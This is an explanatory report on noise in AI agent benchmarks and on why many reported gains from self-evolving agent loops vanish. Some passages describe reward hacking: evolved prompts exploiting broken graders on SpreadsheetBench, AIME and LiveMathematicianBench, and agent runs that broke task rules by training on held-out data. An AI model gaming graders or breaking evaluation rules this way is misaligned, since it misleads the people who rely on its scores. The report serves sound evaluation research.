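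Runs usually diverge almost immediately. Half of the pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and by the 56th at temperature 0, both within about the first 1% of a typical run. Many runs that diverge still end in the same result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier because differences have more time to build up, but they didn't test this.

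### How large the noise is

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table shows the average score and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
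| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

In these experiments, an unchanged agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature 0 didn't lower the standard deviation in any of the six pairings. It seems to have raised it in four, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

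Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web programming benchmark, ran several of these models three times each. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025 between runs, far more than the 0.001 gap between the two models. Claude Fable 5's scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Some benchmarks are much noisier than SWE-bench Verified. *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated unchanged agents four or five times and found standard deviations of 4.5 points on one benchmark, 10.4 on another and 14.5 on TerminalBench.

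The amount of noise depends on the tasks. If an agent has a chance $p_i$ of solving task $i$, and its results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its score over $n$ tasks is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to the variance between runs, while a task it solves half the time adds the most. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time and failed one every time, so all the variation in passes came from the other 16. Noise also falls as the number of tasks grows. A benchmark with 100 tasks has about 2.2 times the noise of one with 500 similar tasks.

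This formula also gives a better way to measure noise than comparing the total scores of a few runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends estimating the variation on each task and then combining the estimates. In an example with five runs of 100 tasks, where each task has a 50% chance of success, the typical error in the noise estimate is about 22 times smaller than when comparing total scores.

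### Differences between machines

Two runs with the same model, harness and tasks may still give the agent different amounts of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's system had been treating these amounts as strict limits and shutting down any container that exceeded them, even for a moment.

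Anthropic compared six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits. Removing the limits raised the success rate by 6 points and cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure failures fell but the success rate didn't clearly change, because most of the agents whose containers crashed would have failed anyway. With even more resources, agents could succeed with methods that were previously impossible. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many standard software packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during installation, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

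The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic staff also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they didn't measure this.

Repeating a run on the same machines doesn't remove such differences. If one agent always has more memory than another, the average of a hundred runs will still favour it. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless both agents had the same documented setup.

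Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks count. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of such problems. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose researchers run an old and a new agent $N$ times each, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each agent's average score then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The difference between the two averages has a larger standard deviation, $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$, because both averages vary. This is called the standard error of the difference.

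By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. This requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. But if the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, bad luck would push the observed gain below the threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true gain must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. If the true gain is $\Delta$, then

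$$\Delta \ge (z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge 2\sigma^2\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta}}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ and $z_{\beta}=0.84$. With $\sigma = 1.5$ points, a 2-point gain requires $2 \times 2.25 \times (2.8/2)^2 \approx 8.8$, or 9 runs of each agent. A 1-point gain requires 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

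The table gives Bjarnason and colleagues' results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiments.

| True gain | Runs of each agent, σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An evaluation's resolution is the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. With $\sigma = 1.5$, the resolution is about 5.9 points with one run of each agent, 3.4 with three and 1.9 with ten. A researcher who runs each agent once and reports a 2-point gain therefore has little evidence of an improvement.

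These figures are for a benchmark with 500 tasks. If the office agent's benchmark had 100 tasks of a similar kind, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points, and you would need eight runs of each version to confirm a true gain of five points.

The smallest numbers in the table are too low because they were calculated as if $\sigma$ were already known, and you can't estimate $\sigma$ from a single run. The formula also covers only noise in fixed agents, but a method that rewrites an agent may produce a better or worse one each time.

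### The choice of tasks

Even 36 runs of each agent show only which one is better on the tasks tested. An employer wants to know which would do better on similar tasks outside the test. Wang illustrates the difference with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and each gives the same answers every time. Their scores therefore have no run-to-run noise, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

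In 2024, developers still published most benchmark scores without a margin of error. Miller adapted standard statistical methods to benchmarks by treating their questions as a random sample from a much larger set. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right in a single run, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which includes variation from both the choice of questions and run-to-run noise. For a score of 60% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points. If two agents scoring near 60% had attempted separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 3.1 points.

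Miller recommends giving both systems the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for different systems, so much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out.

For example, suppose an old and a new method attempt the same 500 tasks once each. The new method solves 40 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 25 that the old one solves. On the other 435, both succeed or both fail. The gain is $(40-25)/500$, or 3 points, and its standard error is

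$$\frac{1}{500}\sqrt{40+25-\frac{(40-25)^2}{500}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}.$$

The gain is about 1.87 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points, so the new method might be no better than the old one or considerably better. If the new method had solved one more of the tasks that both failed, the result would have been significant. The evidence would have been almost the same, so it would be a mistake to call the first result a failure and the second a success.

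Running both methods several times and averaging the results for each task could settle whether the difference between them is real. In an example from Wang, two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point scored 1.7 standard errors apart on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. Averaging each task's results over five successive saved copies of each version raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. Wang found that in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of tasks, so averaging can help a great deal.

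However, averaging repeated runs can't remove the noise from the choice of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference as small as 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Under the same assumptions, unlimited repeats would lower this only to about 6.6 points, and detecting smaller differences would require more questions.

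Those questions also need to be reasonably independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate. The same problem affects agent benchmarks with several versions of each task. UnderSpecBench, for instance, has 2,208 prompts but only 69 task families.

A leaderboard also compares many systems at once. Six equally good models form 15 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 0.75 false differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired comparison to more than two models and corrects for these false differences.

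### 584 runs on one task

Benchmarks average over many tasks, but a company may want an agent for a single job. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied how much results vary on a single job. Each agent had to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agents could train the program on flights from 2005 and check their progress on flights from 2006. The researchers scored the finished program on a million other flights from 2006 that the agents never saw. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight as riskier than one that left on time, so guessing would score 0.5. The original program scored 0.7148.

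The 584 runs came in three parts. The first covered six harnesses with six models, usually with three runs per pairing. The second covered three of those harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and 52 runs per pairing. The third covered the same three harnesses with a larger model, GLM-5.3, and 52 runs per harness.

In the second part, every run that followed the task's rules improved on the original program. But the average scores of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation within a pairing, 0.0107. In a comparison of two harnesses on the same model with three runs each, the weaker harness would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

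Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated how many runs each comparison would need, using nearly the same formula as Bjarnason and colleagues.

| Comparison | Observed difference | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The harness figures may be too low, because the researchers chose the widest gaps after seeing the results, and such gaps are partly luck. Even the two models were hard to rank from one run of each, because the smaller one scored higher 28% of the time. The larger model's advantage also varied by harness, from 0.0152 with pi to 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode.

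In the second part, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five trained the program on the 2006 flights that were only for checking progress. The other five used information from the whole batch of flights to predict each one. Without these ten runs, the highest score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Training on the extra data may have really improved the programs' predictions, but an employer who picked the top score would have picked a program from a run that broke the rules.

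Finding one good program takes far fewer runs than ranking agents does. Rejecting any rule-breaking attempts and keeping the best of three raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single attempt, almost as much as switching to the larger model. Keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. Most of the benefit came from avoiding an unusually bad run.

Much of the improvement was specific to the 2006 flights. When the same programs were tested on a million flights from 2007, their average gain over the original program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, about a third of its earlier size. Of the 446 programs that followed the rules, 33 did worse than the original. The advantage of keeping the best of three attempts shrank to 0.0022, and pi's larger benefit from the bigger model was no longer statistically clear. More runs on the 2006 flights would have given a more precise estimate of the original gain,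 but wouldn't have revealed this drop.

Costs varied even more than scores. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, the job cost an average of $0.08 at list prices in the pi harness and $1.86 in Claude Code, 23 times as much. Most of the gap came from the prompt cache, which lets a provider charge less for text it has recently processed. The cache supplied 97% to 98% of pi's input but only 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. If the cache had supplied the same share of Claude Code's input as of pi's, the job would have cost about $0.20 in Claude Code. Caching worked normally when Claude Code used a newer version of the model, so the problem was specific to Claude Code with the older version.

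Each of these cost averages comes from only three runs, and identical runs can also vary widely in cost. Three runs of Hermes with the same model cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

All these numbers come from one task, and scores on other tasks may vary more or less between runs. The researchers also used hosted models, which the providers could have changed between runs. A company that wants to rank agents for its own work would therefore need to measure how much scores vary on that work first.

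## Why many reported gains of self-improving agents disappear

Many recent methods try to improve an agent automatically by changing it, testing it and keeping the changes that score higher. If the scores are noisy, these methods can keep changes that don't help. They usually leave the language model unchanged and edit an artifact, a saved piece of text or code that the agent uses. The artifact may be a prompt, a skill (written advice for a kind of task), a memory of past tasks or the code of the harness.

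These methods run in a loop. A language model called the proposer reads the agent's recent attempts and writes a new version of the artifact. The agent then uses the new version on some validation tasks, and a rule called the selector determines whether to keep it. Researchers call this process agent evolution.

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) report the largest test so far of whether the published gains are real. They ran seven methods with up to six models on four benchmarks, in 1,030 independent runs with more than 2.1 million attempts at test tasks. The table shows how the methods worked on three of the benchmarks. Some rules differed slightly on the fourth, Terminal-Bench.

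| Method | What it changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt-Lite | A skill document | An edit that raises the validation score by at least 2 points |
| GEPA | A prompt | Rewrites that beat their parent on three training tasks; validation scores decide which to develop further |
| Trace2Skill | A skill document | Every edit |
| ReasoningBank | A store of notes | Every note |
| HarnessLens | Instructions, skills and tool descriptions | The best validation score among edits that passed a check on a few training tasks |
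| Meta-Harness | Harness code | The best training score of five candidates |
| AHE | The agent's whole workspace | The best validation score of five versions |

Every validation score came from a single attempt at each task.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a proposer writes ten new versions of the office agent's instructions, and with each one the agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, the same as with the original. If the developer tests each version once on 40 tasks, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/40}$, or about 7.7 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 72% on average, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the true success rate. The loop keeps that version and records a gain of 12 points, but in a retest the version would score about 60% on average.

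The lucky score also makes real progress harder. Suppose the next version has a true success rate of 65%. To replace the current version, it has to score above 72% rather than 60%, and on 40 tasks it has only about a one-in-five chance of doing so.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured it in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs. When the loop chose between versions using 16 test items, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 items it had never used. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

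They also tested GEPA with 16 validation items. On a task that sorts questions by type, its validation score rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. When GEPA started from its best earlier version, its validation score rose by another 25.0 points, but the real gain was 1.6. A loop's own record of its progress is therefore poor evidence of real improvement. GEPA's paper used separate test sets, so these figures don't show that its published gains were inflated in the same way.

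### Two sources of variation

A separate test set removes this bias but not all the luck. Testing the same artifact again gives a different score, and running the whole method again gives a different artifact. Zeng and colleagues split the variance of a reported score accordingly:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the evaluation noise, the variance between repeated tests of one artifact, and $\tau^2$ is the variance in true quality between artifacts from separate runs. To estimate them, the researchers ran each method 8 or 16 times and tested each resulting artifact 8 or 16 times. The variance of one artifact's scores gives $\sigma^2$. The variance of the artifacts' average scores includes both $\tau^2$ and leftover evaluation noise of $\sigma^2/M$, where $M$ is the number of tests per artifact, so the researchers subtracted $\sigma^2/M$ to get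 $\tau^2$.

For example, GEPA with GPT-5.4 nano on ALFWorld's household tasks had a $\sigma$ of 2.9 points and a $\tau$ of 7.4. If a developer already has one GEPA prompt and wants to know whether it beats the old prompt, only the 2.9 points of noise matter, and she can reduce that noise with more tests. Both kinds of variation matter if she is choosing between GEPA and another method, and their combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{2.9^2 + 7.4^2} \approx 7.9$ points. More tests of her current prompt won't tell her how good the next run's prompt would be.

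### How many runs a ranking needs

Reported leads are small by comparison. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers and compared each proposed method with its strongest competitor. The median lead was 3.4 points, and half of the leads were between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six averaged more than one run of the method.

To find how many runs would confirm such a lead, the researchers used the standard sample-size formula with $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$ as the variance. They also simulated results tables with one run of each of the four methods that evolve text, and checked how often these tables ranked the methods in the same order as their averages over all runs.

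| Benchmark | Runs per method for a 1.2-point lead | For 3.4 points | For 6.6 points | One run finds the best of four | One run ranks all four correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 51% | 29% |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 73% | 24% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 181 | 23 | 6 | 33% | 8% |

Random guessing would pick the best method 25% of the time and get the full ranking right 4% of the time. Single runs did fairly well on ALFWorld despite its noise, because the methods differed more there.

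On Terminal-Bench, the four methods were often nearly equal. GEPA, Trace2Skill and ReasoningBank averaged 73.5%, 72.7% and 71.9% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, so choosing the wrong one of these three would have made little difference to the score. Even eight runs can't show for certain which of them is best. The low 33% is therefore stronger evidence that a published ranking means little than that someone relying on it would lose much performance.

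Testing each artifact repeatedly can reduce the number of runs needed. With enough tests, confirming a 3.4-point lead on Terminal-Bench would take about 3 runs of each method instead of 23, because most of the variation is evaluation noise. On ALFWorld, where the artifacts themselves differ more, the number would fall only from 19 to 9.

### What the large gains consist of

Some published gains are far too large for noise to explain, such as the 36 to 45 points that SkillOpt-Lite's paper reports on SpreadsheetBench. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks with three models. An AI agent flagged instructions in the evolved texts that might explain each gain. The researchers checked these by hand, wrote one rule per benchmark, usually a single sentence, and added it to the original prompt.

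In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark where the gain exceeded 3 points, the added rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The researchers then repaired the graders that rewarded a shortcut, either by restoring the benchmark's official grading or by judging answers by their meaning. When they rescored the same artifacts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on five of the benchmarks.

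| Benchmark | What the grader rewarded | Gain from evolution | Gain from one rule | Gain from evolution after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Values instead of formulas | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | A bare whole number | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One particular answer option | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | A value without units or words | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
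| HotpotQA (linked facts) | The shortest possible answer | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

The SpreadsheetBench grader released with the method read cells without recalculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. The evolved instructions were to enter computed values instead of formulas. Many users would prefer formulas, because they update when the data change.

In LiveMathematicianBench, some multiple-choice questions include an option stating that a stronger result can be proved, and that option was correct in all 85 questions where it appeared. With the evolved skill, which included an instruction to prefer that option, Luna chose it in 92% of the test questions where it was correct. With the one-sentence rule, Luna chose it in only 27%, which is why the rule recovered so little of the gain. The evolved skill also included a reason for the choice and repeated the instruction just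 before the final answer.

Other evolved rules supplied a requirement that the prompt had left out. For example, the version of OfficeQA released with SkillOpt-Lite omitted the official instruction to answer with a bare value. On AIME, Luna scored 11.5% with the original prompt under the released grader and 80.3% under the repaired one, so it could already solve most of the problems but wrote the answers in a form the released grader rejected. Discovering such a requirement is useful if the user's software needs a bare number, but it doesn't make the agent better at mathematics, and a developer who knew the requirement could have written it in one sentence.

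Loops find these shortcuts because the rewards are large. Under the released SpreadsheetBench grader, writing values raised the score by about 30 points, and all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano discovered it. Under the repaired grader, it still raised the score by about 6 points because the recalculating software couldn't handle some formulas. Six points is only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, about the difference expected from chance. Only 2 of 12 artifacts evolved under the repaired grader kept the behaviour.

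The researchers chose each rule after reading the evolved texts, so the audit shows that one rule was enough to produce most of the gains, but not that the texts contained nothing else useful.

### Gains that survived

GEPA's gain on HotpotQA remained after the repair for all three models, at 5.5 to 7.6 points, because the agent had become better at finding the right articles. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, traced a similar improvement with another method. One question was who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness reused the question as its second search and never reached the article on George Litto in 128 attempts. The evolved harness searched for a name from the first search's results. It reached the article in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

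On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness and AHE raised the scores of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Luna by 16 to 32 points, although Zeng and colleagues found no shortcut in the benchmark's grader. The original agent could see only the last two steps of its own history, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. This was a real fix, and like the shortcuts, it was a single change that helped with most tasks at once.

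An agent's gain can also be real even if the agent can't do anything new. On LawBench, which asks models to predict criminal charges, Kim and colleagues found that an evolved harness raised pass@1 by about 25 points. About 21 of those points came from tasks that the original harness had already solved at least once in 64 attempts. The evolved harness solved seven tasks that the original never had, but lost four that the original had solved.

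### Why small improvements don't accumulate

A loop that finds no shortcut may stall because the proposer writes nothing useful, or because the selector can't distinguish useful proposals from the rest. Zeng and colleagues argue that the selector is the cause, and call this the Resolution Hypothesis.

They first had a proposer write 100 skills from the records of ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They then tested every skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The estimated success rate was 49.2% for an average skill and 61.8% for the best skill on each task. Most of that gap was luck, because 100 equally good skills would have produced an apparent best of 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills really were better. The paper also reports that the best single skill beat the average by 8.3 points across all ten tasks. That figure isn't corrected for luck, and a rough calculation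 suggests that the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could lead by about that much.

The researchers then tested methods of choosing between skills on another pool of 100 skills. Choosing the skill that scored higher on one attempt identified the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The selection rules of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, which used two attempts, were right 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the full record of an attempt were right 45.4% to 49.0% of the time.

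This test was harsh because the selectors compared skills one task at a time, where a single attempt can only pass or fail and two skills often tie. Real methods have more information because they add up results over many tasks.

Retesting complete runs gave stronger evidence. The researchers took eight runs each of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA with two models, and retested every version on the same validation tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of one. The gains recorded during evolution had reached 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on retesting they ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. All the runs began from the same artifact, but by the end the standard deviation of their true quality was about 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and model.

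If noise causes the stall, more careful tests should help. In a further experiment, SkillOpt-Lite averaged 16 attempts per validation task instead of using one. The mean test score of its final artifacts rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. With a single attempt, an ordinary version would sometimes score 80% by luck, and no later version could beat that score. Averaging required 16 times as many validation attempts, and the researchers don't report what gains the same money would have produced if spent differently.

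Hu and Tang's results support only part of the hypothesis. A larger selection set raised the real gain on question sorting by 6.4 to 10.5 points but made no clear difference on school mathematics, where there was little to gain. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version, so in some runs even a perfect selector would have had few good rewrites to choose from.

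The tests of proposers and selectors used only Terminal-Bench tasks and mainly DeepSeek V4 Flash. The evolution runs on that benchmark were short, with three rounds for SkillOpt-Lite and at most 128 scored attempts for GEPA, so longer runs might find more. Zeng and colleagues plan to release their data once a publisher accepts the paper, so nobody else can check the analysis until then.

### Betting on a change before accepting it

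*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for accepting changes. The old and new versions attempt the same questions, and the rule ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. The rule starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the new version at each remaining question. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the new version once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

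If the two versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely and the stake stays at 1 on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the developer checks the result, so the developer can stop the test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary significance test, checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks favourable can push the false positive rate above the stated limit.

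ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the only way to make a large gain. A loop that kept every change that raised the score accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on 120 fresh questions. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. When no large gain was available, the loop accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

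The guarantee covers each decision separately, so a run that tests 100 useless changes could still accept about five. PACE also tends to miss small gains. In the earlier example of a 3-point gain, where the new method won 40 tasks and lost 25, bets of one half would leave PACE's stake at $1.5^{40} \times 0.5^{25} \approx 0.33$, lower than it started. With bets of that size, the stake tends to grow only if the new method wins more than about 63% of the contested tasks. Bets of one fifth would leave the stake at about 5.6, still short of 20.

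In Hu and Tang's main study, none of the three stricter rules beat the ordinary loop over whole runs. A conventional paired test, for example, missed 7.4 to 12.3 points of real improvement on question sorting. ZayxShawn had also reported that the ordinary loop made the weakest model 4.9 points worse. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in early trials but not in their main runs. Accepting useless changes may therefore waste effort and inflate the recorded score more often than it harms the agent.

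### Whether gains carry over to new tasks

A gain that comes from learning particular tasks should disappear on other tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 45 Terminal-Bench tasks to evolve harnesses for three models, another 10 to choose the best version, and another 34 to test it. The average score on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

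The same researchers found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of long computer games whose unfamiliar rules an agent has to work out. Evolving the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. These games left much more room for improvement and gave detailed feedback throughout, so good changes were easier to recognise. The agents wrote themselves tools, such as one that compares successive images of the game. But they adapted the harness to each game separately, so the result doesn't show that a harness evolved on one game would help with another.

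*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested whether a second round of evolution can build on the first. After a round on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks, GEPA's pass rate on those tasks had risen from 62.5% to 70.8%, and its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, including lessons about particular tasks. When the researchers added ten new tasks, GEPA's agent passed 54.5% of attempts, compared with 56.8% for the original agent. Their own company's method, which rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do, reached 72.7%.

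The long list of task-specific lessons is good evidence that GEPA had learned the test. The scores are much weaker evidence because, with two attempts at each of 22 tasks, the gap between 54.5% and 56.8% is a single attempt. The researchers also report only one evolution run per method, and in Zeng and colleagues' experiments one run was seldom enough to rank methods on this benchmark.

### Programs and model weights

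Zeng and colleagues studied only artifacts that guide a fixed model, so they leave open whether the same limits apply to program evolution, in which the loop improves the program that solves a task. Rerunning a finished program takes little compute and usually gives the same result, so small improvements are easier to detect. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system of this kind that speeds up low-level programs called kernels, and compares a language model with a fixed rule for directing the search. Given equal time, the language model did better on 35 of 38 problems, but it had also produced 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When both had tried the same number of candidates, the language model was ahead on 15 problems and behind on 23. The gains accumulated because the scores were reliable, but the model's choices were no better than the rule's.

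Some other methods change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) by training it on its own answers. Researchers sometimes count a problem as newly learned if the original model never solved it in many attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this measure by evaluating Qwen3-8B twice, with no training in between and 128 attempts per problem each time. The model appeared to have learned 7 of the 25 competition problems it hadn't solved the first time.

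The researchers then pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model for a more reliable baseline. Training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that Qwen3-8B had rarely or never solved. Three forms of self-training improved results on zero to two of them.

### Making improvements easier to detect

Comparing an unchanged system with itself, as Xu and colleagues did, shows how large a gain luck can produce. Zeng and colleagues suggest reporting both $\sigma$ and $\tau$ so that readers can judge whether a lead exceeds the noise. They also recommend testing proposers and selectors separately. A researcher can measure a proposer by the best artifact among its first $K$ suggestions, and a selector by the quality of the artifact it picks from a fixed pool.

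They also suggest scoring parts of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it can see the error messages when it checks its work. This measure had 13 to 57 times less noise variance than the final pass or fail. However, the behaviour also has to affect whether the agent solves the task. For example, Trace2Skill raised the share of edits that the agent followed with a test by 8.7 percentage points, without a detectable change in how many tasks the agent solved.

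Other safeguards keep the final test out of the loop. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) gives every method the same budget and the same ways to request a score, and keeps the final test data outside the environment where the method runs. Hu and Tang tried scoring the starting version and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used. This took a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget and removed the exaggeration on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A check this precise would usually expose a false gain of 15 points, but confirming the office agent's five-point gain would take a few hundred unused tasks.

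## What a new method has to be compared with

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it depends on the old agent as much as on the new one. Suppose the office agent's rise from 60% to 65% holds in repeated runs, on unused tasks and under a corrected grader. The gain may still mean little if the old version ran on an outdated model, or if the new version costs three times as much per task.

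*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such choices matter for two published methods that give an agent a memory. In both, a language model writes notes after each task for the agent to use on later tasks. Agent Workflow Memory writes short step-by-step recipes from successful attempts and shows the agent all of them. ReasoningBank also draws lessons from failures and retrieves only the notes that seem most relevant. The main test was WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks such as finding a product in a shop or a route on a map.

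### A stronger starting point

The table compares the gains reported in the methods' own papers with the gains Ye and colleagues measured using a newer model and harness, averaged over three runs.

| Method and model | Tasks | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (published) | 812 | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro (published) | 684 | 46.7% | 53.9% |
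| Agent Workflow Memory, GPT-5 mini (retest) | 812 | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| ReasoningBank, GPT-5 mini (retest) | 812 | 54.8% | 56.3% |

On the 684 tasks from the ReasoningBank paper, the new agent scored 55.3% without memory, slightly more than the 53.9% published for the older agent with memory. A developer could have matched the published result by upgrading the model and harness. Adding ReasoningBank to this stronger baseline raised the score by 1.5 points (p = 0.23, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 23% of the time). After three more runs of each version, the gain was 1.4 points and p was 0.07, so memory may have a small real benefit.

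The newer model can't be the only reason the gain shrank. When Ye and colleagues went back to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used in ReasoningBank's paper, memory raised the score by 2 points, from 49.0% to 51.0%, compared with the published gain of 7.2 points. The newer harness, the different set of tasks and luck may all have contributed.

Weaker agents don't always gain more, even though they have more room to improve. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the harnesses of several other models. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 44 points from a starting score of 53%, while the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the stronger model of each family gained more, probably because each model had to rewrite its own harness. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's runs were getting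 longer because its harness was deleting information it needed. The model attributed the longer runs to pointless repetition and changed the harness to delete even more.

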